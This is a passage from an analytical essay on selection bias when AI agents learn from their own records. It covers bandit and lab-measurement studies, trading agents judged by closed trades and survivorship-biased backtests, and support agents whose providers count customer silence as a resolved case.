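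The hot-stove effect depends on the agent not seeing what the option it avoids would have paid. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, showed GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash the payoffs of both options after every choice. One option usually paid 1 but lost 10 a tenth of the time. The models avoided it right after a loss, but that reaction had almost vanished by the second choice after the loss. They reacted strongly to the latest result, and they still saw the option's results when they avoided it.

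### New candidates or second readings

In most of these bandit tasks, the model had only a few options and could return to any of them. A laboratory may have thousands of candidates but be able to make only a few dozen measurements. Measuring a promising candidate again guards against a lucky first result, but leaves one fewer measurement for new candidates.

Karim and Keon (2026) tested this choice in *Explore or Confirm?* in October 2026, using a simulated laboratory in which they knew every candidate's true value. Each candidate was a string of four letters, and only 7 percent of the 160,000 candidates worked. An agent had 15 rounds of four measurements, then nominated one candidate. Each measurement had random error with a standard deviation of about 7 percent of the true value. The agents had no tools and relied on the history in the prompt.

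The researchers divided each agent's shortfall into two parts. Exploration loss is the gap between the best existing candidate and the best one the agent measured. Selection loss is the gap between that measured candidate and the one the agent nominated. For comparison, the researchers also ran a simple script that retested its current best candidate once per round and used its other measurements to test small changes to that candidate. The table shows the results on a computer-generated set of candidates, where the best possible value was 8.76.

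| Agent | Measurements spent on retests | Exploration loss | Selection loss | True value of final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |
| Scripted rule | 23.8% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 |

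Every model made worse picks than the scripted rule, but for different reasons. Opus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek chose well among the candidates they had measured but measured too few. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored almost as well as the scripted rule and then made the best-of-many error. In 78 percent of its runs, it nominated a candidate it had measured only once.

The three models that retested most had trouble generating new candidates. Giving them a summary of their own readings changed the share of retests by less than five percentage points. Giving them a list of ten promising untried candidates cut it by 18 points for Opus, 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31 for DeepSeek. On real data for the protein GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements without the list. The list raised the true value of their picks by more than three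 units, which closed most of the gap between them and the scripted rule.

These three models ran with reasoning turned off. Turning it on for two of them lowered the share of retests only to 69 percent for Opus and 82 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents with tools or a planning system might behave differently.

The right amount of retesting depends on how far apart the best candidates are relative to the noise. In the generated set, the ten best differed by less than a third of the noise's standard deviation, so one unlucky reading could easily make the best candidate look worse than others. On GB1, the ten best were spread over almost three standard deviations, and the best scripted rule used less than 1 percent of its measurements for retests. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro retested more, at 11 percent.

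To test whether late checks would have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro on the generated set, Karim and Keon replayed its runs and replaced the last round with retests of its top three candidates. This recovered only 23 percent of its selection loss. By then the model had dozens of candidates it had measured once, and four measurements could recheck only a few of them.

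## Trading agents that learn from closed trades and surviving stocks

An agent's choices can also determine when a result enters its log. Many trading logs record a profit or loss only when the agent closes a position, which for a stock it has bought means selling it. An agent that sells its winners quickly and holds its losers therefore fills the log with wins. Suppose an agent buys 100 stocks. Half gain 4 percent and half lose 4 percent. If the agent sells 40 of the winners and 10 of the losers, 80 percent of the trades in its log are wins, although only half of the stocks it bought gained.

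| | Gained 4% | Lost 4% | Share of wins | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0% |
| Closed | 40 | 10 | 80% | +2.4% |
| Still open | 10 | 40 | 20% | −2.4% |

A winner has a 0.8 chance of reaching the log and a loser a 0.2 chance, so the selection ratio is 4. Every record in the log is accurate, and the trading account still shows the paper losses on open positions. The agent is misled only if it judges its strategy by the closed trades.

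The distortion fades if the agent eventually sells its losing positions. Suppose it opens two positions a day, one it sells at a gain after 5 days and one it sells at a loss after 50 days. After 60 days, the log holds 55 wins and 10 losses, or 85 percent wins. After 250 days, it holds 245 wins and 200 losses, or 55 percent wins. The log is most misleading early on, when the agent is deciding whether to keep using the strategy.

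Even in a complete log, the share of wins is a poor guide to profit. Suppose an agent sells a stock once it has gained 4 points or lost 16, and the price is equally likely to rise or fall by the same small amount at each step. The agent will win 80 percent of its trades and make nothing on average, because four gains of 4 points cancel one loss of 16. An agent should look at its average return as well as its share of wins, and include open positions in both.

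### Judging skill from what was sold

Investors sell winners more readily than losers, a habit economists call the disposition effect. Researchers have found it in stocks, employee stock options and real estate, and in countries including Finland, Taiwan and the United States. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, tested whether it also leads investors to overrate themselves. They suspected that people judge their investing by their number of wins and losses, and count only the positions they have sold. The participants in *Investor Memory* misremembered their results, but an investor with a perfect memory could still make this mistake.

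The researchers first asked clients of a Dutch bank to estimate how their 2019 returns ranked among the bank's retail investors, then compared 1,479 clients' answers with their trading records. After controlling for actual rank, each additional realized gain, net of realized losses, was associated with a self-estimate 0.36 percentile points higher. That is a small difference, but clients who actually ranked ten percentile points higher rated themselves only 1.6 points higher, so one extra net gain was associated with about the same difference as two percentile points of actual performance. These correlations don't establish that realizing gains raised the self-estimates, because some clients may have both sold their winners and ranked themselves highly out of a wish to think well of themselves.

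To rule that out, Gödker and colleagues ran an experiment in which a computer did the selling. The 301 participants chose stocks from lists that mixed a few good ones, which rose 60 percent of the time, with ordinary ones, which rose 40 percent of the time. After most rounds, the computer sold one stock from each person's portfolio. For one group it sold a winner whenever there was one, and for the other a loser. Everyone could see their paper gains and losses, and their pay depended on the whole portfolio.

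| | Computer sold winners | Computer sold losers |
|---|---|---|
| Sales at a gain, out of 8 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Average final portfolio | $197.92 | $198.01 |
| Good stocks picked, out of 18 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Good stocks they thought they had picked | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Chance they gave themselves of a top-half finish next time | 59% | 47% |

The two groups had done equally well, but the group whose winners the computer had sold was 12 percentage points more confident. People's confidence had no clear relation to how well their whole portfolios had done.

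Explaining the selection didn't help. In a later experiment with 305 people, the researchers told participants in advance which stocks the computer would sell, and the gap in confidence was still 18 points. Players in Barron and colleagues' investment game also relied on a selective file after learning how it was compiled.

The extra confidence affected how many stocks people bought next. In another experiment, 602 people went through the same kind of forced selling and could then buy up to six new stocks. Buying three maximized expected profit. Among those whose winners the computer had sold, 55 percent bought more than three, compared with 42 percent of the others. The 13-point gap fell to 9 points when the researchers allowed for differences such as how much each person had invested before the forced selling. Buying four stocks instead of three lowered the expected final sum only slightly,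 from $211.15 to $210.75, but selling winners early can cost more in real markets. Odean, whose earlier research the paper cites, estimated that the stocks investors sold at a gain went on to beat the losing stocks they kept by 3.4 percent over the next year.

All this evidence comes from people, and a language model might weigh the same information differently. But an agent that retrieves only closed trades is in a worse position than the participants, because it doesn't see the paper losses at all.

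### Stored rules for holding losers and trimming winners

In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) let agents running on five language models trade with simulated money at live prices. Each account started with $10,000. From April 13 to May 13, 2026, the agents could trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 US stocks, with a new round of decisions every four hours. In one version of the test, they started with an empty memory and could add entries that described a market condition, what had happened under it, and a rule for next time.

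The agent running on Qwen3-Max, a model from Alibaba, ended the month with 11 entries in its memory. On May 8 and 9, while the cryptocurrency Solana was rising strongly, it repeatedly retrieved two of them. One was advice to hold a cryptocurrency position until good news arrived if it was down 2 to 4 percent and involved no borrowed money. The other was advice to consider selling part of a position that was up 3 to 8 percent after an unusually fast rise. The agent kept its holding in another cryptocurrency, Ether, and missed Solana's rise. Over the month its account gained 0.3 percent, while the same model without a memory gained 6.8 percent.

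Together, the two rules codify the disposition effect. An agent that follows them will tend to close small winners before small losers. Its log of closed trades will then show mostly wins, which makes the rules look successful.

Any link between a skewed log and the rules is only an inference. Zhao and colleagues don't mention one, and they attribute the low return to the cautious content of the memory. The agent could look up its open positions, so it wasn't limited to closed trades. Both rules also resemble ordinary trading advice, which the model could have learned in training, and either may be sensible in some markets.

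For all five models, the account with a memory lost less in its worst 5 percent of intervals than the account without one. The month's return was higher with memory for two models and lower for three. Each model had only one account with memory and one without, so these differences in return may be due to chance.

### Valuing every trade on fixed dates

A trading agent can avoid the bias from closed trades by valuing each trade after a set time, whether or not it has closed the position. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, describe an agent whose memory does this 1, 7, 14, 28, 90, 180 and 360 days after each trade. It leaves each result blank until the date arrives, so that no future price can leak into an earlier decision. The result after *h* days, as a percentage of the portfolio, is

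100 × *d* × shares traded × (price after *h* days − price at the trade) / portfolio value before the trade

where *d* is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale.

In the opening example, the agent would value all 100 purchases, including the 40 losers it still holds, and would find 50 percent wins and an average result of zero. Its most recent trades would still have blank results, but the blanks don't favor wins because they depend on a trade's age, not on whether it is winning.

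The formula also evaluates sales. If the agent sells a stock at a 4 percent gain and the price rises another 6 percent over the next 28 days, a log of closed trades shows a win, but the 28-day result for the sale is a loss because the agent would have done better to wait. An agent that habitually sells winners too early could see the cost in its own records.

The method has some traps:

- A 28-day result isn't the profit the agent made if it sold after three days, so the log should contain both figures.
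- Purchases of one stock on successive days share most of the same 28-day period. Twenty such results contain much less information than 20 separate ones.
- With seven dates to choose from, an agent that reports the most flattering one is picking the best of many.
- If a stock stops trading before the date arrives, the record needs the final payout, which may be zero. Leaving it blank would remove failures from the log again.

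Li and colleagues found that adding both the memory and a step in which a model reviews the results reduced risk and slightly reduced returns. They didn't compare fixed dates with a log of closed trades, so the case for fixed dates rests on the arithmetic, and how much fixed dates improve an agent's decisions is unknown.

The formula multiplies by the number of shares traded, so a trade the agent decided against always scores zero. A trading agent can check such decisions more easily than most other agents can, because anyone can look up what a stock did afterwards. A bank, for example, can't find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. The trading agent can log every trade it considers, with the price at that moment, and later calculate what the rejected ones would have made or lost.

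Suppose an agent considers 300 purchases and makes 100 of them. After 28 days, 55 percent of the purchases it made show a gain, and so do 54 percent of the ones it rejected. Most of its wins came from a rising market, and its choices added almost nothing to its success rate. The agent couldn't learn this from a log of the 100 purchases alone. The Qwen3-Max agent could similarly have used a record of rejected purchases to see what it missed by staying out of Solana.

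The agent has to record each rejected trade when it decides, because a list drawn up afterwards could easily favor the trades that turned out to be memorable. The estimated results of rejected trades are also less certain than the results of real ones, since a large order would have moved the price.

### Companies that dropped off the list

A complete log of trades can still mislead if someone chose the stocks with hindsight. Designers usually evaluate trading agents with a backtest, a trial of a strategy on past market data, and an agent can fill its experience store from the same kind of trial. A common shortcut is to test today's members of a stock index over the past ten years, which leaves out every company that dropped out of the index in that time. Some of these companies were delisted, meaning an exchange stopped trading their shares. Delisting can follow a bankruptcy, a takeover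 or a failure to meet the exchange's rules. A takeover can benefit shareholders, since the buyer may pay more than the market price, but a list of today's companies leaves out nearly all the ones that went bankrupt.

The omission can make a losing strategy look excellent. Suppose 100 stocks lose half their value, after which 40 of them double and 60 become worthless. Someone who put the same amount into all 100 after the fall would lose 20 percent. A backtest on today's list includes only the 40 that recovered, so buying after a steep fall appears to double the investor's money every time. An agent that learned from this backtest would store a rule with 40 wins in 40 trades.

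The remedy is a point-in-time list, which gives the members of the index on each past date, including companies that later failed. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) recommend such lists in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*. They reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 1.2 percent, or about two, discussed survivorship bias.

They also point out that a complete list doesn't remove the bias from the model. News coverage follows active companies, so the text a model learns from probably contains less about those that quietly disappeared. Benchmark questions written from the news are also rarely about companies heading for bankruptcy.

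Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, estimated how much the choice of list affects measured returns for smaller Indian companies. Ranse compared the 252 stocks in the Nifty Smallcap 250 index in September 2025 with 1,437 stocks estimated to have belonged to it at some point since 2016. An equal investment in each current member would have returned 26.2 percent a year, and the full list 21.2 percent. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 5.3 percentage points a year under different assumptions about which sizes of company to include.

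Failures account for only part of that gap. Of the 1,185 stocks that had left the index, 232 had stopped trading. Ranse estimates that about half of the others had grown too large for the index and half had become too small. Today's list also includes companies that were much smaller in 2016 and grew into the index later, so a backtest on that list can count their early growth. The size of the gap is uncertain because the exchange doesn't publish past membership. Ranse reconstructed it from the value of shares traded, a rough substitute for company size.

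The two portfolios differed little in the first year, when few stocks had left, but the gap grew as more stocks left. A longer backtest is usually more reliable, but if it uses today's list, it also leaves out more of the stocks that failed.

### Two trading agents on a fuller list

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built FINSABER, a system for testing trading strategies over two decades. It uses historical membership lists for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and includes stocks that were later delisted. They used it to retest FinMem and FinAgent, two agents that had appeared to do well in tests of five or six stocks over about six months.

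Part of FinMem's reported advantage disappeared even before Li and colleagues changed the stocks or the dates. The FinMem paper reported a gain of 61.8 percent on Tesla from October 2022 to April 2023. When Li and colleagues ran FinMem on GPT-4o-mini for the same period and included trading commissions, it gained 19.9 percent. That was still far better than buying and holding the stock, which lost 20.5 percent. On Microsoft, a reported gain of 23.3 percent became a loss of 7.1 percent, while buying and holding gained 21.2 percent.

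The researchers then extended the test to cover 2004–2024, or as much of that period as each stock had data for. They tested the agents first on the same well-known companies and then on stocks drawn from the historical lists. The table shows annual returns for some of these tests.

| Stocks | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 37.8% | 42.2% | 59.8% |
| Netflix | 23.9% | 12.6% | 16.8% |
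| Random picks from the historical lists | 6.7% | −0.1% | 4.5% |
| Picks with strong recent returns | 9.9% | 3.6% | 14.0% |

Buying and holding, which takes no skill, earned 38 percent a year on Tesla and 7 percent on the random picks. Anyone who chooses Tesla for a backtest today already knows that it was one of the great successes of the period. A strategy that owned it for much of that time would look good whatever its merits.

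On the random picks, both agents did worse than buying and holding. On stocks with strong recent returns, FinAgent earned more than buying and holding, with smaller swings on average. But its average Sharpe ratio, the return above that of a safe investment divided by the volatility of the return, was 0.10, compared with 0.38 for buying and holding. Each measure is an average over many separate tests, so a few very large gains may have raised FinAgent's average return without raising its average Sharpe ratio much. After allowing for general market movements, FinAgent's extra return was small enough to be due to chance.

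The advantages claimed for these agents largely disappeared in tests covering 20 years and more than 100 stocks. But FINSABER doesn't show how much of the change came from survivorship, because moving from four famous companies to the historical lists added many ordinary companies that are still trading as well as failed ones. A cleaner test would run the same agent over the same years, once on today's index members and once on the historical lists. The agents also ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, models from 2024, so we can't infer from these results how well current models would trade.

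### Short tests, trading costs and knowledge of the future

Three other problems inflate backtests, and adding the failed companies doesn't fix any of them.

A short test may cover only one kind of market and miss how an agent performs in others. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of TradingAgents, whose designers reported Sharpe ratios of 5.6 to 8.2. The test covered three large technology companies over the first three months of 2024, when their shares were rising. In FINSABER's tests, FinMem's average Sharpe ratio was −0.97 in years when the S&P 500 fell by at least 20 percent, compared with −0.28 for buying and holding. In years when the index rose by at least 20 percent, both agents tested did worse than buying and holding because they were too cautious. Nguyen and Pham also report that FinMem's 23 percent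 gain on Microsoft became a 22 percent loss when the test period changed slightly and trading costs were included.

Costs matter most for agents that trade often. Nguyen and Pham estimate that buying and then selling a stock typically costs 0.1 to 0.2 percent of its value. At that rate, an agent that turned over its whole portfolio on each of 250 trading days would lose 25 to 50 percentage points a year. Several of the most impressive published returns exclude these costs, including HedgeAgents' gain of 405 percent over three years. In FINSABER, commissions used up a share five to nine times as large for FinMem as for FinAgent, because FinMem traded so much.

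A language model's training data may also include the outcome of the test period, which causes look-ahead bias. Text from 2024 probably covers the winners and losers of 2022, so a model trained on it may be recalling the answer when it seems to predict. Retrieval from the web can cause the same bias, because publishers revise old pages and search engines rank them by later interest. Kong and colleagues cite a case in which a search limited to documents from before 2020 returned material shaped by the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. In FINSABER, look-ahead bias would have helped FinMem and FinAgent, so it can't explain their poor results.

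The remedies can work against each other. A longer backtest covers more kinds of market, but it also reaches further into years the model has read about. A test that starts after the model's training ended avoids that problem, but for a recent model it can cover only a few months. Nguyen and Pham propose five minimum standards:

- a test period that the model can't already know about;
- a point-in-time list of stocks;
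- results for several separate periods;
- returns after costs;
- more than one kind of market.

None of the eight systems they scored met more than two.

### What live tests add

In a live test, the agent makes each decision before anyone knows the outcome, so the model can't have read about the result and nobody can remove a stock from the list because it later failed. A test on data from after the model's training has some of the same advantages. Nguyen and Pham report that most agents failed to beat buying and holding in one such test, StockBench, which used prices from March to July 2025.

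The two live tests described above are too short to show which agents trade well. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the models' ranking by return kept changing during the month. In the version where several agents worked together, pairs of models swapped places between consecutive observations in 29 of 180 comparisons. Among the five models, Qwen3-Max had the highest return without a memory and the lowest with one.

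TrustTrade's live test ran from January 1 to February 18, 2026, on Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia. Li and colleagues report that it balanced return and risk better than agents using a single model or a simple trading rule. But all three stocks are very large technology companies, and seven weeks is too short to test most of the agent's own memory. By the end of the test, no trade could have a 90-day result, and only those made in the first three weeks could have a 28-day one.

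A rough calculation shows how long a live test would have to be. After *T* years, a strategy's average return above a safe investment is expected to be about

Sharpe ratio × √*T*

standard errors above zero. For a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which is better than buying and holding achieved on the random picks in FINSABER, this reaches two standard errors only after 16 years. After one month, it is about 0.14. A one-month test can reveal that an agent breaks its trading limits or misreads its own positions, but it can hardly distinguish a good strategy from a lucky one.

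Short live tests also tend to miss rare crashes, and simulated orders don't move prices as large real ones would. Live tests can themselves have survivorship bias. Zhao and colleagues left one account out of their comparison of returns because its agent, running on Grok 4.20, never completed the test properly. It got stuck making huge batches of nearly identical requests, including 1,363 in a single response. The researchers explained the exclusion, and an incomplete account has no final return to compare. But an estimate of how reliably such agents trade should count the breakdown as a failure, because someone who had trusted that agent with real money would have had to deal with it.

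## Support agents that count silence as a solved problem

A trading agent can look up how a stock's price moved after a trade, but a customer support agent often can't find out whether its answer worked. After the agent answers a question in a chat, some customers confirm that the answer helped, some ask for a person, and many write nothing more. The silent customers include people who followed the instructions and solved their problem, people who gave up, and people who phoned the company instead.

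Before a support agent can learn from its past conversations, its owner has to decide which ones went well. Providers already label some conversations "resolved", mainly to bill their clients and report results. Because the label already exists, it is an obvious way to choose which conversations go into an experience store as examples of good answers. How well this works depends largely on how the provider labels conversations in which the customer stops replying.

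### What providers call a resolution

Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its support agent, Fin, resolves. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. A conversation therefore counts as resolved when a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. It can count even when the customer has asked for a person, if Fin first requests some details and the customer stops replying.

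Silence after a clarifying question doesn't count as a resolution, because Fin hasn't answered anything yet. Intercom also cancels a resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. The rule for counting silence affects both the bill and Fin's reported resolution rate, which combines confirmed and assumed resolutions.

HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* describes a similar rule with a time limit. Zendesk, Ada's *Resolution rate optimization* and Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describe an additional step in which a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent resolved it.

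| Provider | Does a customer who stops replying count as resolved? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | Yes, after an answer | Intercom reverses it if the customer returns to the same conversation |
| HubSpot | Yes, if the agent shared a source or carried out an action | The customer must not ask for a person or trigger a handoff rule within 72 hours |
| Zendesk | Only if a model approves | The model reads the text after 72 hours of silence; the rest count as "contained", which is free |
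| Ada | Only if a model approves | The answer must be relevant, accurate and safe; idle web chats end after 24 hours |
| Atlassian | Only if a model approves | The agent must have given a complete answer |

At HubSpot, a complaint on the fourth day changes nothing, because the status is final after 72 hours.

*The AI resolution rate gap*, by Jovanović, shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Jovanović's employer, Outlearn, sells a competing agent and counts a conversation as resolved only if the agent closed it without human help. By that rule, the agent resolved 45.9 percent of 29,003 conversations between October 2025 and August 2026. It handed 5.7 percent to a person, and the other 48.4 percent ended with neither result. Counting those silent exits as successes would raise the resolution rate to 94.3 percent.

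Jovanović also compared the resolution rates advertised by ten other providers, which ranged from 60 to 98 percent, and found that only three said what they counted as a resolution. The count missed Ada, which defines the term in its documentation. None of the ten gave the number of conversations behind its rate, so readers can't tell from the rates which agent solves more problems.

### A thousand conversations

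Suppose a support agent has 1,000 conversations and solves the customer's problem in 600 of them. Of the other 400 customers, 150 ask for a person and 250 stop replying. If silence counts as success, the log shows 850 resolved conversations, a rate of 85 percent instead of 60. Of the 850 records the agent might copy, 250 (29 percent) are failures.

Every solved conversation here gets the "resolved" label, as do 62.5 percent of unsolved ones, so the selection ratio is 1.6. The label is about as weak a filter as the health-records agent's judgment of its own work.

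Counting silence as failure would be wrong too. Suppose 200 of the 600 customers with solved problems write "thanks" and the other 400 leave without replying. Counting only the confirmed cases gives a resolution rate of 20 percent, although 62 percent of the 650 silent customers got what they needed. The confirmed conversations are probably better examples, but customers may say thanks only to be polite. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) describes a customer who thanked the agent for its help with a refund and then gave the conversation the lowest rating, calling it "too convoluted".

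A model that reads the conversations that end in silence can separate some of the failures from the successes. OpenAI, whose models Ada used, reports that Ada's judge model agreed with a human reader on 80 to 90 percent of conversations in Ada's own tests. But the human reader also sees only the text and can't tell whether a promised refund arrived.

Potteiger compared GPT-5.4's estimates of customer satisfaction with customers' own ratings. The model assessed 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform, and 3,911 of the customers had also left a rating from 1 to 5. It identified only 31 percent of the 355 conversations that customers had rated 3 or lower, and about half of its low scores were false alarms. Classifying the customer's tone identified 30 percent, with even more false alarms. Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, which owns the platform that ran the analysis,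 but the modest result is not good publicity for the company.

These figures give only a rough idea of what such a check might achieve, because a low rating isn't the same as an unsolved problem. In the example's 850 records, a check with the same error rates would remove about 78 of the 250 failures and 18 of the 600 successes. Failures would still make up 23 percent of the remaining records. A check that correctly judged 85 percent of failures and 85 percent of successes would reduce that to 7 percent.

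### Customers who leave a chat without a word

*Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often customers leave without closing the chat. The customers were waiting for a human employee, and many typed their question while in the queue. If the employee then answers and the customer never writes again, the log looks the same whether the customer read the answer or had already gone. Across 17 companies, an average of 22 percent of conversations were ambiguous in this way, ranging from 3 to 70 percent. As far as the researchers know, every company treats these customers as served.

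One of the companies, a US telecommunications firm, supplied 332,978 conversations from May 2017, of which 24.4 percent were ambiguous. The researchers read a random sample of 650, decided whether each customer had left before being served, and used most of the sample to train a classifier on the words and waiting times. The classifier correctly labeled 91 of the 100 conversations they had set aside for testing.

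The classifier labeled 51.8 percent of all the ambiguous conversations as abandoned. The firm already knew that 5.1 percent of all its customers had closed the chat while waiting. Adding the customers who left without closing it raised the total to 17.7 percent, so about 71 percent of those who left did so silently. The true total may be slightly lower, because only 47 percent of the conversations in the hand-read sample were abandoned. At that rate, the total would be just under 17 percent.

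The silent customers also differed from those the firm could see leaving. The firm believed from the visible cases that people gave up after 7.3 minutes on average. The average was 15.9 minutes when the silent customers were included.

These customers left before anyone answered them, so the 17.7 percent doesn't apply to people who read an AI agent's answer and then go quiet. Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov (2026), in *What You Say Versus When You Say It*, come closer to that case, because they looked at how conversations end. Their 70,662 chats came from a US food delivery company, where human employees worked with reply suggestions from an AI system. Only 5,145 chats ended with a clear sign of success, such as thanks, and no later complaint about being cut off. The outcome was uncertain in 65,421, or 93 percent. (The paper gives 86 percent, but its own counts give 93.)

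The researchers estimated that the company's system had closed about 19 percent of chats too early. They couldn't establish the outcome of most chats individually, so they used a method that works from a few known cases and many unlabeled ones. The system may therefore log a customer as having no more questions when they are only slow to reply, for example because a delivery has arrived at the wrong house.

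### Who answers the survey

Many companies ask customers to rate the conversation, but few customers do. In Potteiger's data, 5.55 percent of conversations had a rating, and 70 percent of the ratings were fives. According to Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT*, Intercom's clients sent surveys after 39 percent of conversations and got answers to 21 percent of those, so 8 percent of all conversations had a score.

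Park, Cha and Rhim (2018) estimated how customers who left no rating would have answered in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*. Of 166,843 chats with Samsung's customer service, 16.2 percent had a rating, and 79.7 percent of the raters were neutral or satisfied. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these ratings from the text and the pauses in the conversation, then applied it to the unrated chats. It predicted that only 45.5 percent of those customers were neutral or satisfied, which lowers the estimate for all customers to 51 percent.

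If the prediction is right, neutral and satisfied customers were almost four times as likely to answer the survey as dissatisfied ones. But the network learned only from customers who answered. If customers who ignore surveys write differently from equally satisfied customers who complete them, the estimate could be far off.

Survey scores can be too high or too low. Suppose 10 percent of the customers with solved problems in the example answer a survey, and 5 percent of the other customers do. The company gets 60 good ratings and 20 bad ones, for a score of 75 percent. If instead 5 percent of the customers with solved problems and 15 percent of the others answer, it gets 30 good ratings and 60 bad ones, for a score of 33 percent. The true rate is 60 percent in both cases. Intercom reports that responses cluster at the two extremes, so the direction of the error depends on whether delighted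 or furious customers are more likely to respond.

The survey can be wrong even if everyone answers, because a rating measures more than whether the agent solved the problem. A customer may give a 1 because the agent correctly refused a refund, or a 5 because it promised a refund that never arrives. Customers may also hold AI agents and human employees to different standards. Intercom compared survey scores with a model's scores for the same kinds of conversations at 53 client companies. When human employees handled the conversation, the model's scores were 10 percent lower than the customers'. The model also gave rated conversations higher scores than unrated ones, which suggests that satisfied customers were more likely to answer.

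For conversations that Fin handled alone, the model's scores were higher than the customers', and Intercom found no sign that satisfied or dissatisfied customers were more likely to respond. Intercom thinks people rate bots harshly. The model may instead overrate answers that another model wrote, and Intercom sells both the agent and the scoring system. Intercom also checked the scores against 2,000 conversations that experienced support staff had rated by hand, and reports a good match, with an F-score of 0.8 (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect). This supports the scores in general but doesn't settle which explanation is right for Fin.

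### Where the hard cases go

Conversations with the 150 customers who ask for a person carry the correct label, so they don't make the agent's record look better, as conversations with silent customers do. Ada, for example, marks a conversation "Not Resolved" as soon as the agent hands it over. But these customers tend to have harder problems, and an experience store built from resolved conversations omits their cases.

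Suppose the example's 1,000 conversations consist of 700 simple requests, such as resetting a password, and 300 hard ones, such as disputing a charge.

| | Simple | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Solved by the agent | 530 | 70 | 600 |
| Customer left with the problem unsolved | 120 | 130 | 250 |
| Customer asked for a person | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| True success rate | 76% | 23% | 60% |
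| Success rate if silence counts | 93% | 67% | 85% |
| Failures among "resolved" records | 18% | 65% | 29% |

Hard requests make up 30 percent of what customers ask but only 24 percent of the resolved records, and nearly two-thirds of those hard records are actually failures. An agent that looks up similar past cases for a disputed charge will therefore mostly find bad answers labeled "resolved." Removing the false successes would give it better examples but leave only 70 hard cases in a store of 600, or 12 percent. The store's overall success rate would then mainly reflect simple requests.

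If the company's staff solve 90 of the 100 hard cases they receive, they produce more correct solutions than the agent's 70. But they may work in a ticket system the agent never searches, or settle the matter by phone. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) describes "cold transfers", in which the employee receives no context from the earlier conversation, as more common than transfers with context. If nothing links the two parts of the case, the agent's store may hold the customer's question and the agent's failed answer but not the solution.

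The same sorting makes it hard to compare agents with people. In the example, the agent's logged success rate is 85 percent, so staff who solved 80 percent of their cases would look worse even though their cases were harder. Intercom declines to draw a conclusion from Fin's higher scores for this reason. If a manager responds to the agent's failures by sending every disputed charge straight to staff, the agent stops producing results on disputed charges, and nobody will notice if a newer version could handle them. This is the hot-stove effect again, except that the manager drops the option instead of the agent.

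### A system that learns from support staff

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a system at Airbnb that captures some of what staff know. For each customer message, a model searches a knowledge base of policies, guides and past cases, then drafts two replies. An employee handles the conversation and records four things:

- which draft is better, and by how much;
- whether they used it, and why;
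- whether the documents the model had retrieved were relevant;
- what information was missing that they needed to help the customer.

The last item records knowledge that a log of the model's own answers would lack, such as a policy the search didn't find or a practice nobody had written down. In a comparison of about 2,000 cases, reviewers agreed with 76.5 percent of these notes when staff wrote them during the conversation, but with only 63.9 percent of those written afterwards. The delay made little difference for the other three items.

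In the main trial, 40 employees supplied notes on more than 5,000 cases. After Zhao and colleagues retrained the models on the notes, the top 75 search results contained 70.8 percent of the relevant documents, up from 63.4 percent. The share of correct replies rose from 85.1 to 88.2 percent, and staff used the drafts 4.5 percent more often. Updating the models took weeks instead of three months.

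Part of the gain came from retraining on more examples. When the team used notes that annotators had made outside live conversations, the first figure rose to 67.0 percent and the share of correct replies rose to 86.8 percent. By that comparison, the live notes accounted for about half of the improvement in each.

The system avoids counting silence as success because it learns from what staff think of a reply, not from what the customer does next. It therefore doesn't establish whether the customer's problem went away, and a reply that an employee uses unchanged may still fail. Zhao and colleagues also want to make the notes optional to save time. This would bring back a selection problem, since staff might comment mainly on drafts that annoyed them, and the researchers propose inverse probability weighting to correct for it.

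Systems that rely on users' complaints get much less to learn from. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that answers questions for more than 30,000 employees at the chipmaker Nvidia. In three months, the team collected 495 negative examples, about one for every 60 employees. They used these to improve the assistant, in part by replacing the model that directs each question to the right source with one a tenth of the size, which was 96 percent accurate. But the number of complaints can't show how often the assistant failed, because most dissatisfied users may have said nothing.

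### Checking who comes back

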